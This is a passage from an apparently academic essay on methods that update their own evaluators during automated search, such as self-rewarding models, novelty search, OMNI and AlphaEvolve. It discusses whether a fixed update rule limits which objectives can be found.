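| Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve | The score, between runs | The mathematician | No written rule |
| Janus | The proxies | Their ranking of real results | The real evaluator and G |
| *MEMENTO* | The scoring program, before the policy search | A vote by language-model judges | The judging procedure |
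| Self-rewarding | The judge's weights | Nothing; the new model takes over | The rubric and training procedure |
| Meta-rewarding | The judge's weights | The model's own comparisons | The rubric and training procedure |
| Novelty search | The archive | Nothing; it updates automatically | The novelty formula |
| OMNI | The list of tasks the agent does well | The agent's success rates | The language model and its instructions |

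For the automatic methods, one can write

F_(t+1) = U(F_t, D_t)

where D_t is the record of results up to round t and U is the rule that updates the evaluator. U is fixed even when F changes every round. This much of the regress argument is correct, but it applies equally to a good update rule and a useless one, so it doesn't say how much a search can find.

One reply is that the rule for accepting evaluators may be much broader than any evaluator it accepts. Suppose people compare 200 pairs of videos of the humanoid that could hop or run upright at the same speed, and G is the number of pairs on which an evaluator agrees with them. An evaluator that measures only speed agrees on 120. A language model then proposes one that also measures torso height, which agrees on 160. The new evaluator is accepted because its G is higher, although nobody wrote "upright" into G. A search that uses G can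 therefore choose between gaits that a search using speed alone would treat as ties.

This reply shows that a fixed higher rule can make more objectives selectable. The rule doesn't remove the limit, because it still can't choose between two evaluators that agree with the same number of ratings. If the videos have no sound, for instance, the ratings can't reflect how quiet a robot is. Broad rules are also harder to check. Janus can test its proxies against a real measurement, but OMNI's much broader criterion, "interesting", has no measurement to test it against.

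People can also change their minds when they see results. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study often learned what they wanted when a search gave them something else. The person giving feedback on Eureka's humanoid asked for the torso penalty back only after GPT-4 had dropped it. People can also use information that never entered the search, such as a colleague's objection or a cup that cracked on a real table, even if, as a sceptic could argue, a person's brain is itself a fixed update rule of some kind.

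This shows that people can go beyond the criterion they started with, but it takes a lot of their time and doesn't enable an automatic search to do the same. The new criterion isn't always better, either. Someone who has watched a search fail for weeks may settle for a goal that is easier to score, and the record of revised scores would look much the same as if they had found a better goal.

The third reply is that a search can produce useful things without a final criterion. Novelty search supports this, and so does an experiment with Picbreeder, a website where users evolve images by choosing the ones they like. Researchers set images that users had discovered this way as targets for the same algorithm. In a dissertation that describes an image experiment of this kind, Woolley (2012) concludes that a search aimed at a solution may fail to find it even though it exists. The intermediate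 steps often don't resemble the final result, so a search that selects for resemblance would reject them.

These results show that a search can find a useful result even when its score doesn't measure progress towards it. Someone or something still has to recognise the result. In the maze, a simple check detects whether a robot has reached the exit. On Picbreeder, users' choices guided every step, so people were the evaluator even though they had no final image in mind.

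Searching for novelty alone also works best when there are few kinds of behaviour to try. If the archive records where a robot ends up on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, there are 10,000 possible results, and the search will probably reach the exit. If the archive records the robot's position at ten moments, there are up to 10⁴⁰ combinations, and the search could keep finding new behaviour indefinitely without producing anything a person would want.
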